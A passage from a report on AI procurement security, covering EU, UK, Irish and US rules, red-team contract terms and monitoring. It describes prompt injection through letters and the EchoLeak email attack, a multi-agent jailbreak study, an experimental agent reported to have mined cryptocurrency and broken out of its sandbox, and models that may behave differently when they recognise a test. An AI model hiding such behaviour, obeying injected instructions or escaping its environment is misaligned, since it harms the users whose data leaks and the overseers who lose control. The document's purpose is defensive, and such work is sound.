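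Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook for suppliers from the ministry's Defence AI Centre, with templates for documenting a model, the system around it and the risks of each. The system document is especially useful for security, because a description of the model alone wouldn't include the landlord's route into the housing ministry's database.

### The AI Act and the EU's model clauses

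Unlike the British Code and the ETSI standard, the EU's AI Act is law. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, so a buyer should check which ones already apply to the system it wants. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life and to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the supplier's defences must deal with poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

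Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", which is about as close as it comes to an adversary class. The phrase poorly describes some of the most dangerous attackers. A caseworker who misuses a valid password isn't obviously a third party, nor is an engineer at the developer who alters the weights under orders. A court might well read the words broadly, but a buyer worried about insiders would do better to name them in the contract.

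The Act also classifies systems as high-risk based on their purpose and the harm they could do to people. A system that decides who qualifies for public benefits is likely to be high-risk. The housing ministry's assistant may not be if it only summarises letters for a caseworker, even though it can open thousands of tenants' files that an attacker would want.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI that is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so if an intelligence agency and a housing ministry bought the same model, only the ministry would have to consider the Act. The supplier may still have built the protections the Act requires because it has civilian customers, but the agency can't rely on the Act to make the supplier keep them.

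For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act covers all four obligations that a security buyer would usually want, though mostly to protect the public. Suppliers must test a system before putting it on the market, and the system must be able to record events automatically. A substantially modified system must be assessed again for compliance. Suppliers must also report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days, but an attack that the system resisted wouldn't count. A buyer that wants to hear about near misses, or to hear about incidents sooner, needs a contract term that requires this.

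Public buyers can start from the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, which include a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other systems and a commentary. They replace a draft from September 2023, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. The current text is dated February 2025, and Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* gives 5 March 2025 as the publication date.

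The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) bind only those who sign them, and carry a disclaimer that they are a working document and not the Commission's official position. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* reports that they largely follow the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and that private companies are starting to treat them as a source of good practice. Their main benefit for a buyer is that they turn duties under the Act into promises to the buyer.

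The EU model clauses add little else on security. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells points out that the update left Article 8, the clause on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, essentially unchanged apart from one new paragraph referring to the AI Act. He also criticises the commentary for giving buyers little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract, even though it states that they aren't a complete agreement. His criticism is fair, because a small authority that needs model clauses is unlikely to know what level of cybersecurity is "appropriate" for its system or how to test for it.

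### Australia, American cities and private buyers

Australia's cyber agency has concentrated on risks that arise before a system reaches the buyer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025 with agencies from several other countries, including Canada and Singapore. The guidance covers risks specific to AI and leaves the rest to the agency's general advice on suppliers. It broadly follows the supply-chain part of MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques that Huang and colleagues used in their framework.

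The guidance is therefore most useful against a supply-chain adversary. The housing ministry could use it to prepare questions for the developer about datasets and pre-trained models. The ministry would need something else to defend against the landlord, who can attack by sending a letter once the system is running.

Buyers without lawyers who specialise in AI can also use contract templates. The Open Contracting Partnership lists several, including the EU clauses, the Australian government's AI model clauses, the GovAI Coalition's template vendor agreement (the coalition is a group of mainly local public agencies in the United States) and the contractual clauses of the Society for Computers and Law (a British association for technology lawyers). These templates take effect only when both sides sign a contract that contains them.

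A buyer can find gaps in any of these templates by following one attacker through it. Suppose a city's AI assistant reads emails from residents, and one resident hides an instruction in an email. The city's lawyer can look for terms that require the supplier to test for this attack, to give the city the logs, and to tell the city by a set deadline if the instruction works. The lawyer should also check whether the supplier has to repeat the test when it changes the model.

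The Open Contracting Partnership warns against adding too many requirements. Demands that no vendor can meet may lead to long negotiations or no contract at all, and even a very strict contract can't remove every risk. A small city with one or two interested bidders may do better to insist on a good test for hidden instructions than to ask for protection against every attack in the catalogue.

### Ireland's risk assessment

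Two advisory documents from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) come closest to a threat-based access assessment. The first describes the threats, and the second gives public bodies questions to ask based on those threats. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public-sector adoption* (2026) dates both documents to 30 June 2026.

NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) divides attackers into state-aligned groups, which are usually well funded and skilled, and others, such as criminals and hacktivists, who are motivated by money or a cause. It also tells public bodies to consider insiders, including staff who mean no harm but use AI tools without permission. It lists six kinds of asset, from data to suppliers, and the main threats to each. For AI agents, these include prompt injection and permissions wider than the job requires.

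The assessment's hypothetical scenarios are more useful still, because three of them combine an attacker with the access that the attacker has gained.

| Attacker | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group | The environment in which a public body is developing a medical diagnostic tool | The tool leaks patient records and gives wrong diagnoses |
| A cybercriminal | The platform that coordinates a tax authority's AI agents, through a software vulnerability | The agents pay fraudulent refunds and taxpayers' data is stolen |
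| A disgruntled employee | The data behind an electricity operator's forecasts | Bad forecasts cause shortages and overloads |

In a fourth scenario, which involves no break-in, a foreign ministry chooses a model for its price and performance, and the model's bias towards another state's interests distorts the ministry's diplomatic advice. The assessment doesn't settle whether anyone planned this, but the ministry would need to test for the bias either way.

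NCSC-IE also uses real cases, including the 2025 "EchoLeak" attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could steal information by sending an email with hidden instructions, which took effect when Copilot later retrieved the email to answer one of the recipient's questions. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. The housing ministry's landlord could similarly hide instructions in a letter.

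Another case involved no attacker. The developers of an experimental AI agent reported that it had started mining cryptocurrency without permission and had broken out of its isolated development environment. The agent doesn't fit any of the assessment's categories of attacker, but including the case makes public bodies less likely to overlook agents that misbehave on their own.

The companion document, NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), broadly follows the ETSI standard and asks several questions that belong in a procurement file. It asks whether the buyer put security requirements in the specification or left them until after it had chosen a supplier, and whether the buyer has looked at the company that makes the underlying model as well as the one selling the product. It asks whether agreements set a timetable for reporting incidents and enforceable limits on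 using the buyer's data for training. It also asks whether tests cover attacks such as prompt injection, whether the organisation keeps access logs that nobody can alter, and whether it has tested a way to switch the system off safely if it misbehaves.

These questions suit their readers. NCSC-IE's survey of Irish public bodies found that few had monitoring designed for AI and many struggled to find staff with the right skills. Respondents asked for help with procurement and a checklist of basic controls. But questions are easier to satisfy than requirements. For example, a body can truthfully answer that its contract has a timetable for reporting break-ins even if the supplier has 90 days to report one.

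The Irish documents lack three things a full assessment would need. They describe state-aligned attackers as well resourced but have nothing like RAND's scale, so a buyer can't tell a supplier how much money or time to assume an attacker has. They mention many kinds of access, including administrators' accounts and suppliers' support accounts, without sorting them by what each one lets a person see or change. They also don't give a contract term for each combination of attacker and access.

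A buyer could easily add the last of these. In the electricity scenario, the employee can edit the figures that the AI learns from. Requiring a second person to approve every change would make that harder. The contract could require the supplier to enforce the approval in software and to let a tester with an ordinary employee's account try to get round it. It would be much harder to estimate what the state-sponsored group could reach, and an Irish public body would probably have to go back to NCSC-IE for that.

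### The texts compared

| Text and current version | Does it bind suppliers? | Does it name adversaries? | Does it grade access? | Does it tie requirements to either? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code (January 2025) and ETSI standard (December 2025) | Only through a contract | No, but some provisions treat customers and users as possible attackers | No scale; permissions must be limited to what the system needs | Partly; duties depend on an organisation's role, and operators must act on their own threat analysis |
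| Ministry of Defence directive (V1.1, November 2024) | Only through a contract; it binds the ministry's staff | It mentions adversaries without describing them | Partly, through security classification | Partly; a model's classification follows its data, while assurance follows risk |
| AI Act (2024) and the EU model clauses that largely follow it (February 2025) | The Act does, except for exclusively military, defence or national security uses; the clauses only through a contract | "Unauthorised third parties" | No | No; the strictest duties follow the system's purpose and possible harm |
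| Irish risk assessment and guidelines (June 2026) | No | Yes: state-aligned groups, criminals, hacktivists and insiders | No, though scenarios describe the access each attacker gains | Loosely; the assessment matches threats to assets, and the guidelines ask about controls |

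## Requiring adversarial evaluation

Most official guidance tells buyers to have an AI system tested before they use it, but leaves them to design the test. Adversarial evaluation, or red-teaming, is testing in which the tester tries to make the system fail as an attacker would. If a contract requires only that "the system shall be red-teamed", an integrator could comply by having an employee type offensive questions into the assistant for an afternoon. A useful requirement has to specify which attacker to imitate, how hard the tester should try and what counts as failure.

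### A requirement that a tester can carry out

A landlord who hides an instruction in a letter is one likely attacker on the housing ministry's assistant. The table turns "shall be red-teamed" into a requirement to test the assistant against that attacker.

| What the requirement must fix | Wording for the ministry's contract |
|---|---|
| Adversary class | A landlord or tenant acting alone (OC1), who can send letters but has no account |
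| Access given to testers | Testers send letters through the normal channel. To save time, they also see the standing instructions, the summaries and a log of every database search |
| System version and configuration | The model version, standing instructions, filters, tools and permissions planned for real use, in a copy of the system filled with invented case files. The integrator records all of these and changes none of them during the test |
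| Effort | First, 3,000 letters drawn at random from a much larger pool that the testers prepare in secret. Then two experienced testers spend ten working days inventing new attacks and improving them |
| Measure of success | A leak: the assistant retrieves a record from outside the sender's own case. A false summary: the summary contains the false statement that the hidden instruction asked for |
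| Pass mark | No leaks at either stage, and at most 20 false summaries among the 3,000 letters. The integrator must correct any attack from the second stage that testers can repeat, and the testers then try again |
| Who tests | A firm that the ministry chooses and pays, and that has done no other work for the integrator or developer in the past two years |
| Who sees the results | The ministry sees everything, including the attacks that failed. The integrator and developer see what they need to correct each weakness |

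The two pass marks differ because they apply to different barriers. Software outside the model should limit each search to the sender's case, so one leak means the software has a flaw that an attacker could probably use again. A summary's accuracy depends on the model, and no supplier can honestly promise that a language model will never obey a hidden instruction.

The ministry should write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, an official who needs the system running by April will be tempted to decide that 60 false summaries are acceptable. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) similarly advises American defence and intelligence agencies to set their expectations first and then compare the evaluation results with them. It also points out that a prototype agreement can make the production award depend on those results.

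### What counts as a successful attack

The measure of success can change an evaluation's result more than the choice of model does. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, which first appeared in May 2026, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with five copies of a much smaller model. Each copy had its own strategy, such as role-play, disguising the request or escalating it over several messages. The copies shared a memory of successful attacks, and after each round the software combined and altered the best ones. Over 15 rounds, the five attackers tried to get explosives instructions, a phishing email and help with breaking into a computer system, for a total of 225 attacks on each target.

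Each company's model then graded the other's answers by how fully they complied with the request. By this measure, 60.9 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40.0 per cent of those on Claude succeeded. One of the researchers read every answer graded as a success and kept only those with concrete steps for causing harm. That left 103 of GPT-4o's answers, or 45.8 per cent of the 225 attacks on it, and none of Claude's. GPT-4o had often graded Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance.

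A buyer that rejected any model with a success rate above 30 per cent would have rejected both models on the first measure but only GPT-4o on the second.

The figures of 45.8 and 0 per cent are less exact than they look. One person made all the judgements in a single reading and kept no record of individual decisions. That person also skipped the answers that the first grader had scored as failures, and may have missed some harmful ones. The researchers later added three automated graders, which used a published scoring guide. The two that scored every answer rated 42.7 and 44.0 per cent of GPT-4o's answers as harmful, and 11.6 and 4.9 per cent of Claude's. All three graders ranked the models the same way, so the gap is probably real, but Claude's zero depends on a strict definition of harm.

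Both models were out of date by the middle of 2026. The attacks also sought dangerous advice, whereas the ministry is worried about leaks and false summaries. The study is therefore a poor guide to which model to buy, but it is good evidence that a contract should define success by the harm the buyer fears. This is fairly easy for the ministry, because the testers know which false statement each letter asked for and can search the summary for it. People still need to read the doubtful cases and a sample of the summaries the software passed.

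Riegler and colleagues also used the same small model to look for nine security flaws they had planted in a short program. Combined with pattern-matching software, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects crashes, the model found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, it pointed to two of the flawed lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws. The perfect score means little, because the researchers had adjusted the full set of tools to these flaws over five versions. But the difference between the two scores shows how much can depend on the tools around a model.

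If only the developer's model is tested, the buyer learns little about an assistant that the integrator has connected to a database. Testers with poor tools may also miss a weakness that a well-equipped attacker would find. So for attackers more capable than the landlord, the line on effort should also list the software and models that testers will use.

### How many failed attacks are enough

Suppose that every attack has the same probability $p$ of success and that the attacks are independent. The chance that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. If a tester sees $n$ failures and no successes, the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that run of failures would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

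$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 failures the bound is just under 1 per cent. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

An attacker with a low success rate per try can still have a high chance of breaking in after many tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. At 1 per cent and 100 tries, this is about 63 per cent. If a test of $n$ tries finds no successes, using the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ in the same formula gives $1-0.05^{k/n}$, the highest chance of a break-in still compatible with the clean test at that confidence level.

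| Failed attacks in the test, with no successes | Upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance with 100 tries, at that bound | Attacker's chance with 1,000 tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

The ministry can also base the number of test attacks on how many attempts it expects an attacker to make. To be confident that a landlord who sends 100 letters has less than a 5 per cent chance of success, it needs about 5,800 test attacks with no successes. The tester has to make many more attempts than the attacker, which is practical only if software writes and sends most of the letters.

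A pass mark of zero can also be unfair to the supplier. Suppose the ministry wants a rate of false summaries below 1 per cent, and the integrator's system has a true rate of 0.5 per cent. This system would fail a test of 300 letters that allows no successes about 78 per cent of the time. The requirement in the table allows 20 successes in 3,000 letters, which still keeps the upper bound just below 1 per cent. The same system would fail that test only about 8 per cent of the time, so testing more letters helps a compliant supplier as well as the buyer.

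Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how the ministry uses the summaries. A landlord who sent 100 letters might well get one false summary past the assistant. The ministry could accept this if caseworkers had to read the original letter before closing a complaint and somebody would notice 100 letters from one landlord. It should set a much lower limit if the assistant can close complaints by itself.

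### Attackers who learn

These formulas treat $p$ as constant, but an attacker's success rate rises during the attack because they learn from each failure. Someone who discovers that the assistant ignores instructions in white type may try putting them in a footnote, and then in a sentence that looks like part of the ministry's own form.

In the attacks that Riegler and colleagues ran, the success rate against GPT-4o, as measured by the automated grader, averaged 33.3 per cent over the first two rounds and reached 73.3 per cent in the last. A tester who stopped after two rounds would have reported less than half the final rate. Against Claude, the graded rate rose from 6.7 to 46.7 per cent, although the human reader found nothing usably harmful in any of the answers. The attackers may partly have learned to score well with the grader, which is another reason to define success carefully.

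Testers can break the independence assumption too. If a tester tries ten wordings 30 times each and all 300 attempts fail, the result is good evidence about those ten wordings but weak evidence about any others. Treated as a sample of ten, it gives an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the proportion of wordings that work. Drawing the ministry's letters at random from a large pool avoids this problem, but the bound then applies only to letters like those in the pool, and a clever landlord will try to write a different kind.

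Once an attacker posts a reliable trick online, others can also use it, and a system that had a very low failure rate may fail almost every time within a day.

The ministry's requirement therefore has two stages. The first uses the 3,000 letters to produce a rate that the ministry can compare between bidders or versions. In the second, which lasts ten days, the testers can see what failed and change their approach, as a real attacker would. Their report should describe how much skill and time each successful attack took. If they find nothing, the ministry knows that two experienced people failed for ten days, but it can't convert that result into a probability.

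### Red teams for OC3 to OC5

In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues propose that the field write specifications for red teams that match each of the more capable attacker classes, OC3 to OC5. Each specification would set the team's size and expertise, the length of the exercise, the team's initial access to internal code and the complexity of the malware it may use. It would also state the budget and the person-years of expert work, because organisations often underfund red teams, forbid the most effective attacks and then report that they passed.

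The agenda doesn't give most of these numbers, but a buyer could start from RAND's definitions. Hiring ten professionals to match an OC3 operation would be a large but ordinary security project, whereas nobody can hire the 1,000 people of an OC5 operation for a test.

For OC5, Gekker and colleagues would give the smaller team a head start to make up for its size. Testers would begin with an insider's password, physical access to the building, complete knowledge of the system and the kind of network access an attacker might gain through an undiscovered flaw. Intelligence about real attackers would help decide how large the head start should be. The result would show what a state could do once inside, but not how hard it would be for the state to get in.

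In the same way, an OC3 test costs less if the testers start with a caseworker's password.

Red teams also need permission to do things that would normally be prohibited. The agenda's list includes deceiving staff, installing malicious software and testing physical security, sometimes without the security team's knowledge. For a system like the ministry's, everyone whose machines the testers will attack must give this permission, including the developer and cloud host. It is much easier to get before the contract is signed.

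Gekker and colleagues also suggest repair deadlines, such as two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for high-priority ones, followed by a retest. The specification should cover what to do about weaknesses that testers noticed but did not have time to exploit, because a supplier might otherwise argue that these don't count.

These proposals mainly address the risk that a foreign state could steal an AI developer's weights and research or sabotage its important work. They are relevant to the ministry, which fears that a state could work through the developer. They add little to the letter test, because the landlord never needs to enter the developer's network.

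### The GSA clause's right to test

US federal buyers already have a contractual right to run some tests. Under the final GSA clause, as Will quotes it, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM", which can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors it chooses. Security isn't listed by name, but it fits within "safety" or the other factors.

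In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) applies the right to the system as deployed and configured for its users. This is the clause's best feature for a security buyer because an agency with an assistant like the ministry's could test the integrator's permissions and filters along with the model. It would find a database account that was too powerful, which a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would miss.

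The supplier's obligation to support testing became weaker during drafting. Under GSA's March draft, contractors "must provide tools and interfaces" for running the government's tests automatically. Under the final text, as Zava describes it, they must only make their best efforts to do so. Zava recommends trying automated testing during a pilot, which is sensible because the right to test is much less useful if an agency discovers after award that it cannot send 3,000 letters automatically.

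The word "automated" also limits which tests are allowed. It clearly covers the first stage of the ministry's test, but it may not cover two people who spend ten days inventing attacks, and it almost certainly doesn't allow them to trick the integrator's staff into revealing a password. An officer who wants those tests should add them to the order.

Neither account of the final clause mentions an adversary class, an amount of effort or a pass mark. The final clause lets the government suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems and let it last until the supplier had dealt with them. The officer and supplier can still disagree about whether a test result shows a breach, but they can avoid much of this disagreement by specifying the missing terms in the order.

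### Threat-led penetration testing in European finance

European financial regulators specify tests in much more detail. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Authorities select the companies whose failure would matter most and whose systems are mature enough. These companies must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Specialists first work out who would realistically attack the company and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the company's live systems.

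The detailed rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack. Only a small control group within the company knows about the test, so the testers also find out whether the security staff notice them. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or other information, so that they don't spend the remaining weeks on the same obstacle.

DORA's terms for suppliers are especially useful to other buyers. A financial company's contract with any outside technology supplier that supports a critical or important function must require the supplier to take part and cooperate fully in these tests. The company must ensure that any supplier within the scope of a test takes part, and it remains fully responsible for compliance. A cloud provider that has signed such a contract can't easily refuse by citing its standard terms.

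Suppliers have some protection when a test on shared servers could disrupt the service for other customers or expose their data. The supplier and the financial company can then agree in writing that the supplier will hire an external tester for a pooled test covering several financial companies. One of those companies directs the test, so the supplier doesn't have complete control over it.

DORA also requires testers to have suitable expertise and insurance against mistakes. Companies may use their own staff under certain conditions but must use external testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use them. After the test, the authority receives a summary of the findings and the plan for fixing the problems. It then issues an attestation that the company followed the rules for the test.

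The attestation doesn't mean that the company kept the attackers out. DORA has no numerical pass mark, which makes sense for an exercise designed to find weaknesses and train defenders, but a buyer can't use the result to decide whether to accept a product. A bank might also complete the test without learning much about its AI assistant. If the assistant can start payments, the control group should include at least one scenario in which a criminal sends it an email with hidden instructions.

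If the bank buys its assistant through an integrator, the duty to cooperate may not bind the developer, in which case the integrator has to obtain the developer's cooperation.

A ministry isn't subject to DORA, but it can copy the duty to cooperate and the option of a pooled test. These would help most with the part of the system it shares with other customers.

### Objections: cost, secrecy and tuning to the test

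Realistic attacks are expensive. RAND puts the budget for a single OC3 operation at up to $1 million, which could be more than a small authority pays for the whole system. A test that costs more than the harm it might prevent wastes public money, and a bidder will add the cost of testing to its price.

But the cost varies a lot between attackers. Riegler and colleagues attacked commercial models with a small model that runs on an ordinary laptop, and sending a few thousand letters to the ministry's assistant should cost little. People's time is the larger expense. Reading 3,000 summaries at two minutes each takes 100 hours, so the ministry should let software find the planted statements. Small buyers can pay for the letter test themselves and share a deeper test of the developer's systems with other customers. The shared test can't cover each buyer's own permissions and connected documents,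 so every buyer still needs its own test.

A buyer that can't afford the test it needs may find it cheaper to disconnect the assistant from the most sensitive data.

Suppliers object to tests because of the cost and also because a tester's findings could leak. Gekker and colleagues accept that testers must protect this information but argue that secrecy shouldn't be grounds for refusing a test. They suggest using testers with security clearance and giving each reader only the detail they need. This seems right for the ministry, because its security officer needs to see the letters that worked, while the minister needs to know only how many there were and whether the integrator has corrected the problem.

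The buyer also needs to keep its test letters secret, because a supplier that obtains the 3,000 letters could train a filter to recognise them and pass the test without making its system safer. Gekker and colleagues warn that organisations tend to improve whatever an auditor measures and neglect the security that the measure was supposed to represent. The GSA draft of March 2026 addressed this by treating the government's benchmarks as government data. The government would not have had to disclose them, and contractors could not have trained models on them. An agency that relies on this protection should check that the final clause still provides it.

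Even with such a term, a test on a hosted model isn't completely secret, because the developer's servers process every letter. The ministry should assume that the developer could have seen any letter used in an earlier test, and draw a new batch each time.

But complete secrecy would be unfair to suppliers, because tests can contain mistakes. An early version of the flaw-finding experiment by Riegler and colleagues reported a perfect score because the software read the answers from comments in the code. The researchers found the error, but a supplier facing a secret test might never get the chance to point one out. The best compromise is to publish the scoring method and keep the letters secret. If the integrator disputes a failure, the testers can show it the relevant letters and then stop using them.

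The buyer also needs to keep its own copy of the test and of the software that runs it. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals dashboard and API, which customers used to test models. Zava warns that a team relying on such a service may have to rebuild its tests just when it needs them to check a replacement model.

Finally, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, expect future models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated. A model that ignores hidden instructions only in letters that look like tests would pass the evaluation but could still follow such instructions in real letters in the post room. The test letters should therefore look like the ministry's ordinary post, with rambling complaints, bad scans and spelling mistakes.

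## Requiring monitoring and incident notification

A clean test result only describes the system at the time of the test. Attackers later invent new tricks and the integrator connects new tools, so someone has to watch the live system. Monitoring means recording and examining what the system does in use, while notification means telling the buyer about a problem. A supplier can promise one without the other. For example, an integrator could keep complete logs of the housing ministry's assistant but never report that a landlord's letter had manipulated it, or promise to report every attack within a day but keep no logs that would reveal one.

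### What to log and for how long

"The supplier shall monitor the system" is as vague as "the system shall be red-teamed". The table gives more exact terms for the ministry's assistant, assuming the integrator hires a security firm to watch the logs.

| What the contract must fix | Wording for the ministry's contract |
|---|---|
| Events | Every letter, summary and database search, including searches that the software blocked; every login, including those of support staff; every change to instructions, tools, filters or permissions; the model version behind each summary |
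| Retention | 18 months for searches, logins and changes; 90 days for the log's copies of letters and summaries |
| Readers | The ministry's security staff and named analysts at the security firm. The integrator's engineers may read entries about a particular fault, through an account that expires. The developer has no access |
| Protection against tampering | The system sends each entry to the ministry's own storage within a minute, and nobody at the integrator can alter or delete it there |
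| Review | An analyst examines every automated alert within one working day |

Records of blocked searches can reveal a letter-writer testing hidden instructions, and login records can reveal a caseworker looking up tenants in another district. The ministry needs its own copy of these records because a hostile engineer at the integrator could otherwise erase the evidence.

A duty to preserve evidence after an incident can't replace a retention period, because the contractor may have already deleted the logs. GSA's drafts of March and June 2026 would have made contractors keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days after an incident. But if the integrator deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers in July that an engineer has been copying case files since January, it can preserve only the last month's entries. RAND warns that advanced attackers may stay hidden for years, so a buyer worried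 about state attackers has reason to choose a long retention period.

However, the longer logs are kept, the more data an attacker can steal from them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text of letters for a short time and the records of who did what for much longer, because the ministry already has the original letters in its case files.

The ministry can test the monitoring at little extra cost during the adversarial evaluation. It knows which of the testers' 3,000 letters contained hidden instructions, so it can count how many of those appear in the log and how many raised an alert.

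### The GSA clause's record of an agent's actions

Paragraph (f) of the GSA clause gives federal buyers a starting point for monitoring AI agents. As Zava describes it, the contractor must provide a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved, the decisions about which model handled each request, and any access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to obtain this information through a documented API that includes an administrative audit trail.

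For an assistant like the ministry's, the summary could show that the model read a landlord's letter and then searched for a tenant at a different address. A caseworker who sees only the assistant's finished summary would have no reason to suspect this.

According to the clause, the record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This warning is sensible, because a reader can't tell from a list of actions whether a hidden instruction or a bad plan caused them.

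The duty covers these functions only to the extent that the system performs and records them, so a supplier whose product keeps few records has little to hand over. If a required capability doesn't exist at award, the clause allows the contractor to use its best efforts to develop it and to offer an interim means. Zava recommends retrieving one summary during the pilot and checking what is missing. A contracting officer should also name the events in the order and ask for the underlying log, since a summary could leave out an important search.

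### Logs as Government Usage Context

The GSA clause's Government Usage Context category protects logs that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its "nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities, or methods", according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The text of a caseworker's question is usually easy to classify as government data, but usage figures are harder. The March draft of GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* counted logs as government data but excluded technical data such as "performance metrics, token counts, and processing times", provided that it contained no government data or usage context. If the token count for an embassy's assistant tripled between midnight and 4 a.m. on three successive nights, a foreign intelligence service that saw the figures could guess that the embassy was handling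 a crisis without reading any of the text.

The final clause lists workloads among the things a record might reveal, which supports treating the embassy's hourly count as protected. But it also excludes "technical system-level generated information" from its definition of data outputs, and a supplier could argue that token counts fall under this exclusion. The officer can prevent this argument by going through the log field by field. The supplier needs a monthly total for billing, and that total reveals little about a large agency. It probably doesn't need to keep hourly counts for each office after its engineers have checked that the service is running properly.

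According to Will, Jessica Tillipman sees a tension between protecting sensitive information and keeping products useful and vendors willing to sell. She thinks the definition, which resembles a test she proposed, helps clarify the line. The definition gives officials a good way to classify a log, but they still have to decide who may read it.

### The supplier's need to see prompts

A supplier that hosts a model has good reason to monitor what customers send it. Typically, software scores each prompt and answer for signs of abuse, and an employee reads the worst cases. The supplier can also compare accounts. An attacker who spreads 10,000 questions over a thousand accounts may look harmless in each one, and only someone who can see all the accounts will notice the pattern. Monitoring also protects the buyer, for example when a criminal logs in with a caseworker's stolen password.

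The buyer has an equally good reason to hide its prompts, because every person who reads them is a possible insider. A government may also be able to order a supplier to hand over anything it has stored.

Automated detection doesn't remove the conflict, because most alerts are false when attacks are rare. Suppose the ministry receives 5,000 letters a week, of which five contain hidden instructions. A detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless letters. Each week it produces about 50 false alerts and 4.5 correct ones, so about one alert in twelve identifies an attack. If the developer's staff checked every alert, they would read about 2,600 innocent people's letters a year.

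Letson and colleagues report that GSA's June draft called for "eyes off" handling of government data, which broadly means that the supplier's staff don't read it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that integrators can't stop model providers from having people review content, or compel them to disclose a model's intermediate steps. The coalition has an interest in lighter duties, because it represents companies that sell to the government and would have to accept them. But its objection is plausible, because an integrator that buys access on a developer's standard terms has little power to change them.

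The final clause leaves some room for security work, since Will lists security firms among the service providers that may see government data when the contract makes it necessary. A supplier could reasonably say that checking an alert is necessary, but would find it much harder to justify storing every prompt in case it becomes useful.

The ministry can let the developer's software scan each letter in memory and send any alert to the ministry's security firm, without storing the letter. An analyst at the firm reviews the alert and decides whether the developer needs to see the letter. If so, the ministry removes names and addresses, opens access for a fixed time and records who views it. Under this arrangement, the developer may miss an attack spread over several customers because it can no longer compare old prompts. It could still keep a few technical signs of each attack, such as the type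 of concealment used, without keeping the letter.

This still requires the ministry to trust that the developer's software doesn't copy letters as they arrive.

### When only the buyer can watch

On a classified network cut off from the internet, the developer's staff can't see any prompts. This makes the buyer's secrets much safer from the developer, but the buyer has to detect attackers without the developer's help. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks.

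A developer's security team may have seen the same attack tried on many customers, while the officers running a classified network may be seeing it for the first time. The contract should therefore require the developer to supply and regularly update detection software that runs inside the network, and to warn the buyer about weaknesses found elsewhere. The contract should also name engineers with security clearance who can help in an emergency.

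The officers also have to report problems to the developer. If they discover that a certain phrase makes the model ignore its instructions, the developer can't fix the problem until someone reports it. A copy of the log could reveal an operation, so the officers can reproduce the weakness with an invented document and send that instead.

The people who monitor the network may also be adversaries. An administrator who can both query the model and edit the log could steal a report and then remove the evidence. A separate team should keep the log, and the administrator shouldn't be able to change it.

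### What the 72-hour rules require

Several US rules and proposals give a supplier 72 hours to report a problem, but they differ on which problems count. Under the final GSA clause, Wiley explains, a contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of "a material violation of the clause". This can include the theft of data that the contractor failed to protect properly, but an attack may not require notice if the contractor met all its duties under the clause.

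The drafts imposed wider duties. The March draft required notice of an incident within 72 hours, daily updates after that, and preservation of evidence for 90 days, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The draft took its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). FISMA defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. The definition also includes a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

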